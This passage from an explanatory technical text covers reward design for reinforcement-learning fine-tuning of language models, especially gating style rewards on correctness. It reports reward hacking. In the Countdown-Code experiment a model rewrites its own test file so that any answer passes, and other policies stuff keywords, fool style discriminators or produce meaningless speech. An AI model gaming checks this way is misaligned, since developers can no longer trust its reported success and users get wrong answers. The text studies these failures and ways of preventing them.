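2. Measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).
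3. Report how the correction changed the overall scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, even though the ranking of answers stays the same. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels such a change, but other methods may not.)
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, and check that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't affect the conclusion.

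None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to pass. Papers on twelve of them reported better results from a trained policy but didn't track the other features, and none measured the policy's confidence. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested the ODIN policies on human preferences and four benchmarks, none of which would show whether a policy had begun to state wrong answers more firmly.

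The most useful test of the phone company's assistant would be to ask it about both prices it knows and prices it doesn't. An assistant that used to reply "I think it's $59, but check your bill" might now reply "It's $59". A price checker would mark both replies as wrong, but the customer is more likely to act on the second. Even if the assistant passed all four checks, it could still have side effects that the developer hadn't thought to measure.

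## Rewarding style only when the answer is correct

The main alternative to excluding style is a gated reward, which rewards style only when the answer is correct. Unlike the staged design, it rewards the policy for keeping its style while learning accuracy. Verma, whose search agent collapsed when trained on a summed reward, recommends gating on correctness once a policy starts to hack a reward with several objectives.

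### Multiplying correctness by human resemblance

The most thoroughly tested version is VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), which Damani and colleagues developed in their work on program repair. Its reward is

reward = correctness × D

where correctness is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise, and D is a discriminator's probability that the output came from a human.

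The table applies this to the four answers about the $49 plan, using their style scores as D. The last column shows another gated design, in which every correct answer earns 1 point plus its style score.

| Answer | Style | Plain sum, style weight 2 | Correctness × style | Correctness × (1 + style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, stiff) | 0.2 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.77 |
| B (right, looser) | 0.5 | +0.93 | +1.59 | +1.21 |
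| C (wrong, natural) | 0.9 | +0.64 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| D (wrong, stiff) | 0.1 | −1.65 | −0.86 | −0.99 |

Under both gated designs, the two wrong answers get the same negative advantage, so sounding natural no longer helps answer C. If all four answers were wrong, the policy would learn nothing from the group instead of learning from style alone.

Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so VARL's own advantages would be smaller, at +0.025, +0.325, −0.175 and −0.175. The difference matters most when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in a group of four is right, its advantage is three-quarters of its style score, or 0.15 for a stiff answer scoring 0.2 and about 0.68 for a natural one scoring 0.9. With the usual division, it would be 1.73 in both cases. A policy that starts out inaccurate and stiff will therefore learn slowly from its few correct answers.

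Damani and colleagues present multiplying the style and correctness rewards as a way to avoid choosing how much weight to give style relative to correctness, which a developer must do when adding them. In the product, style only scales the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward.

The developer must also choose how to convert the discriminator's output, D, into a score. A common choice in adversarial training is log(D / (1 − D)), which is negative whenever D is below 0.5. A correct reply with D = 0.2 would score about −1.39, less than the 0 for a wrong price, so the policy would score higher by getting the price wrong. Damani and colleagues also considered two formulas that are never negative but have no upper limit, which can make training noisy. They chose D itself because it stays between 0 and 1.

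### Keeping the discriminator useful

The discriminator starts as a copy of the same language model, with an added output for classifying text. It learns from human examples and from the policy outputs that passed the verifier. Otherwise it could learn to recognise machine text by its mistakes, which wouldn't help it compare correct answers.

Half of the machine examples are recent and half come from earlier in training, as in the retrained discriminator for simulated users. Damani and colleagues also pause the discriminator's training when it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly. A discriminator that became too good would score every answer near 0, leaving the policy little to learn from.

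Retraining discourages the policy from overusing any one expression. For a particular feature of the text, an ideal discriminator gives

D = h / (h + m)

where h is how often the feature appears in human outputs and m is how often it appears in the policy's. Suppose 30% of real callers say "bucks" but the simulated customer says it 90% of the time. Replies with "bucks" score 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, and replies without it score 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. The policy will therefore use the word less until its rate matches that of real callers, when both kinds of reply score 0.5. An accuracy reward alone tends to do the opposite, strengthening whichever correct wording is already most common.

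The developer can also control which aspects of the output the discriminator receives. Damani and colleagues do this with a step they call a feature map. For program repair, it removes the model's reasoning and leaves the fixed program. For stories, another language model writes a short description of the plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and the discriminator receives only that description. When the discriminator received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and their quality scores were lower.

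### Bug fixes and short stories

In the program-repair experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 buggy programs and tested it on 500 others. VARL raised the share of programs the model fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on unit tests alone. The VARL model's edits closely matched human programmers' edits in size, whereas the model trained on unit tests alone rewrote whole functions.

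The style reward thus caused no clear loss of accuracy. But this isn't a full test against the staged design, because both reinforcement learning runs skipped SFT on the human fixes, which included no reasoning.

The story experiment did include the staged design. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 popular human stories from Reddit. Since stories have no correct answer, an LLM judge replaced the verifier and decided whether the model's story was better than a human's for the same prompt. GPT-5.5 judged the final results with different instructions.

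VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much less like human ones. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 to this training kept the stories somewhat closer to human writing, though not as close as VARL's, but limited the gain in win rate.

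The staged design started at a disadvantage here because SFT had already made the stories repetitive and less coherent. The judge's verdict also depends partly on taste, so this experiment tests whether human examples can restrain a judge's preferences but provides little evidence about factual accuracy.

### A test that the model can rewrite

VARL's most striking result comes from Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task with a deliberately flawed verifier. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with 54 / 2 + 29. It receives a solution file and a test file, and has to return both. The reward depends on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, so the model can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything.

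Damani and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT on example solutions. They then trained it on the flawed reward alone, with a KL penalty of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. At every penalty setting, more than 96% of its outputs earned the reward by cheating. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained with the original test, which the model couldn't alter.

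This is a weaker argument against teaching style first and then rewarding accuracy alone than it first appears. The policy exploited the verifier, and the runs that failed had no style score, so excluding style couldn't have prevented the cheating. Resemblance to the examples acted as a second check on correctness, because a rewritten test looked unlike most of them.

A KL penalty was a poor substitute for the discriminator, which scores the output as a whole. The penalty compares probabilities token by token. An output that exploits the reward can share most of its tokens with a legitimate one, so its penalty may be small.

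The product also mattered. Suppose the discriminator scores a cheating output at 0.05 and an honest one at 0.5, and that honest attempts are right 20% of the time.

| Output | Plain sum | Correctness × (1 + D) | Correctness × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and passes | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Honest and right | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Honest and wrong | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average honest attempt | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

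Cheating scores higher than an honest attempt under the first two rewards but not under the product, because a low score from either the verifier or the discriminator makes the product low. Damani and colleagues tested the plain sum on this task and found that hacked solutions still earned a positive reward. On program repair, where the tests were harder to cheat and small edits looked human, the sum worked about as well as the product.

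The examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so the discriminator was measuring resemblance to another model rather than to people. About 10% of the examples also cheated. A policy that matched them perfectly would cheat just as often, so the method doesn't guarantee the 1% result. If most of the examples had cheated, the discriminator might have encouraged cheating. Damani and colleagues claim only that their method can discourage hacking when the examples show the desired behaviour.

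For a price or another simple fact, it is still better to fix the verifier. Here that would mean running the solution against a copy of the test that the model can't change.

### How the product can favour a less accurate policy

VARL's reward gives wrong answers no credit for style, but the policy can still become less accurate. The policy's expected reward is the share of its answers that are correct multiplied by the average style score of those correct answers, so a large enough increase in that style score can offset a drop in accuracy.

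Suppose the phone customer can answer formally or casually. Its formal answers are right 95% of the time and score 0.2 for style, so they earn 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 on average. Its casual answers are right only 40% of the time but score 0.5 for style, so they earn 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. Training will favour the casual style, even though casual answers give the wrong price in most calls. Simply adding the correctness and style scores, with a style weight of 1, would favour the formal style, by 1.15 to 0.90.

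Rewarding correct answers with 1 + style avoids the problem in this example, giving an average reward of 1.14 for the formal style and 0.60 for the casual one. If style scores run from 0 to 1, a correct answer receives between 1 and 2 points, so the less accurate style can receive a higher average reward only if it is right more than half as often as the other. Reducing the bonus narrows that range further, but it reintroduces the weight that the product was supposed to make unnecessary.

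Whether to guarantee a point for passing depends on how far the developer trusts the verifier. The guarantee protects correct answers that sound stiff, but it would also have rewarded the rewritten tests in Countdown-Code. Without it, the discriminator can block cheating but can also remove nearly all the credit for an honest, correct answer.

*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, gives every correct answer 0.25, plus up to about 0.86 for intermediate steps that match a reference solution and agree with the final answer. A wrong answer gets nothing for its steps. Right and wrong answers can both get up to 0.10 for following the required format, but that is too little for a wrong answer to score higher than a right one.

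A correct answer can also score below its group's average. Yan and colleagues prove that this can happen under a summed reward even when correctness and the secondary scores are unrelated, and it can also happen with gating. If answer C had given the right price, the products for the four answers would have been 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0, with an average of 0.4. The correct but stiff answer A would then get an advantage of −0.59, and training would make it less likely.

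*Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes this problem in a gated reward for brevity. A correct answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. A wrong answer earned 0. If half the correct answers are short, the average reward is 0.75 times the share that are correct. The longer correct answers therefore fall below average once more than two-thirds of the group is correct. As a problem became easy, training started to suppress correct but longer answers.

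The report's remedy is to set any negative advantage for a correct answer to 0. Training still reinforces the short correct answers and discourages the wrong ones, but it no longer directly discourages the long correct ones. The same change would protect answer A and would be easy to add to a gated style reward.

Gating can still work better than an ungated reward, as *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found for length. In runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, rewarding brevity only in correct answers led to higher accuracy and shorter answers than rewarding it in all answers. When brevity also counts in wrong answers, a short wrong answer can get about as much reward as a long correct one, so the policy gets a weaker signal to shorten its correct answers. A program can measure length exactly, so this comparison tests the gate without an unreliable style judge.

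### Checking the words in expressive speech

Speech developers can use a transcript to check whether a model said the right words. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* describes a model that reads a given line aloud in character, after SFT on speech from Chinese television dramas. In reinforcement learning, a speech recogniser transcribes each clip, and the reward depends on the share of characters that are wrong. If this error rate is above 0.2, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is

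style score + 15 − 10 × error rate

The style score compares the clip's delivery with the real actor's. A pretrained speech model receives the text of the line, the generated clip and the text again. It then calculates how probable the actor's recording is as a continuation by averaging the log-probabilities of the recording's speech tokens. The actor's recording should be easier to predict if the generated clip has a similar delivery.

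The researchers also trained the model on each part of the reward alone. The table shows results for lines with earlier dialogue as context, though the listeners' ratings also cover some lines without it. Listeners rated, from 0.5 to 5, how well the delivery suited the character and scene.

| Training | Character errors | Style score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.33% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
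| SFT, then accuracy reward | 0.78% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| SFT, then style reward | 61.14% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| SFT, then both | 1.13% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

In the accuracy-only run, an example of the staged design, the model's speech lost much of the expressiveness it had learned, and its rating fell by 0.85. Adding the style reward raised the rating above its level after SFT but produced about one more wrong character in every 290, so leaving style out was clearly the worse choice for this task.

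The style-only run, which produced the meaningless sounds described earlier, got the best style score and the worst listener rating. A developer who tracked only the style score would have chosen the least intelligible model.

These runs don't show whether the gate was necessary, because none used the same reward without it. Each percentage point of error already subtracted 0.1 from the reward, slightly more than the average style score rose from SFT to the final model. That penalty alone might have prevented the meaningless sounds.

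The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) uses a more gradual gate for a model that generates speech, music and sound effects. For speech, the reward is

(match with the instructions / 100) × exp(−3 × error rate)

and falls to 0 if the error rate exceeds 0.5. To measure the match, an audio model describes the clip in words and a language model compares the description with the instructions. The developers average four of these comparisons to reduce noise. An error rate of 10% multiplies the reward by 0.74, and one of 30% multiplies it by 0.41.

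The developers also discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.02, which prevents GRPO's normalisation from turning trivial differences in style into large advantages. The finished model did well in listening tests, but they don't report a version trained with a different reward, so the results aren't evidence for using a product as the reward.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives some support for a gradual gate when correctness is a matter of degree. With right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor penalizes length only in correct answers. With continuous scores, the multiplier shortened answers while matching the task reward of standard GRPO. Versions that applied the penalty only above a fixed score did worse and made answers too short.

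But a low transcription error rate doesn't guarantee that the facts are correct. If a spoken assistant gives a price as "thirty-nine" instead of "forty-nine" in a 20-word reply, the error rate is 5%, and the StepAudio formula multiplies the reward by 0.86. With a style match of 90, that reply earns 0.77, while a reply with no word errors and a style match of 70 earns 0.70. A phone company would need a separate check that sets the reward to 0 whenever the spoken price is wrong.

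### A small bonus for writing style

When a model imitates a particular person, a correct answer is one that agrees with what that person said. In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) trained an audio-language model to answer questions about music as individual Reddit users would. After two rounds of SFT, they used a variant of GRPO in which an LLM judge rated each answer's agreement with the user's own answer from 1 to 5. They converted these ratings to rewards from 0 to 1. An answer rated at least 4 could earn another 0.15 for matching the user's personality and 0.15 for matching their writing style.

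An answer rated 3 earns 0.5 whatever its style. An answer rated 4 earns 0.75, or 1.05 with both bonuses, which is slightly more than a perfect answer earns with neither. The gate therefore stops style from raising the reward for a poor answer, but style can still make up for a minor disagreement. With the writing-style bonus alone, the answer rated 4 would earn 0.90, less than the perfect answer.

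In tests on ten people whose data wasn't used in training, the original model scored 77.9 out of 100 for similarity to the person's writing style, and the fully trained model scored 80.5. The score for facts about the person's background went from 89.1 to 88.4, a change small enough to be chance (the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +1.0). Liessens Dujardin and Miao didn't train a version without the bonus, so SFT could account for the whole improvement in style.

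### Writing the style checks as code

Another way to reduce style hacking is to score only features that a program can check. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for open-ended requests with a method called RLVRR. For each training prompt, GPT-4o-mini reads a reference answer, lists keywords that a good answer should contain, and writes short Python functions that check stylistic features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of the style and keyword scores, so a response can still earn credit for style when its keyword score is low.

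They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the full reward and again with parts of it removed, then averaged each version's scores on five tests of open-ended requests.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Content and style | 31.1 |
| Content only | 28.3 |
| Style only | 18.1 |
| Style, plus a simple count of keywords | 17.8 |

Adding the style checks to the content score improved the results, although some of these tests reward good presentation. In the last row, Jiang and colleagues scored content only by the share of keywords that appeared, and the policy learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Their full method prevented this by also comparing the keywords' order and frequency.

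Like any search for "$49", though, this score could give full marks to "It's $49, or maybe $59", so a gate based on it would let the contradiction through.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether such a reward interferes with training on exact answers. They trained one model on 10,000 mathematics problems with a verifier, and another on 5,000 of these problems plus 5,000 open-ended requests scored with RLVRR. Both averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, but the second scored higher on open-ended requests, 30.7 against 22.6. A third model, trained with a standard reward model scoring the open-ended half, averaged 50.4% on mathematics and scored 28.2 on open-ended requests. A developer can therefore reward style on separate prompts without an obvious loss of mathematical accuracy, at least in single runs with this model.

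Coded checks work for length and formatting, but Jiang and colleagues don't use them for tone. They expect the model to learn tone indirectly through the keywords. A program could count contractions or filler words in a simulated customer's replies, but the policy could satisfy that check by adding "um" to every sentence.

### Style hacking among correct answers

A gate catches errors only in the facts that its verifier checks. Suppose the simulated customer says, "It's $49 a month, and they told me it drops to $39 next year." If the brief mentions no such discount, the second half is false. A program that looks only for "$49" will accept the reply, and a discriminator may score it higher because real callers volunteer details like this. In the forecasting task, a gate on temperature and wind would also have missed an invented trough.

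Even with a perfect verifier, a policy can hack the style score among correct answers, and this matters more as accuracy improves. A policy that is right 95% of the time will get every answer right in about 66% of groups of eight. All the answers in those groups earn the same correctness reward, so the style score alone determines their advantages. If the scorer is a fixed discriminator, the policy can learn to fool it, as the simulated users did by writing fewer, longer messages, while still stating the right price.

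The gate limits the damage to style, which may be acceptable for a weather forecast but not for a simulator that has to sound like real callers. Retraining the discriminator makes such tricks harder to sustain, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes training less stable, a problem they reduced but did not eliminate. Developers who use a gated reward should therefore have people compare correct answers from several points in training with real human ones. If the style score keeps rising while people find the answers less natural, developers should stop training or replace the scorer, even if accuracy is still improving.
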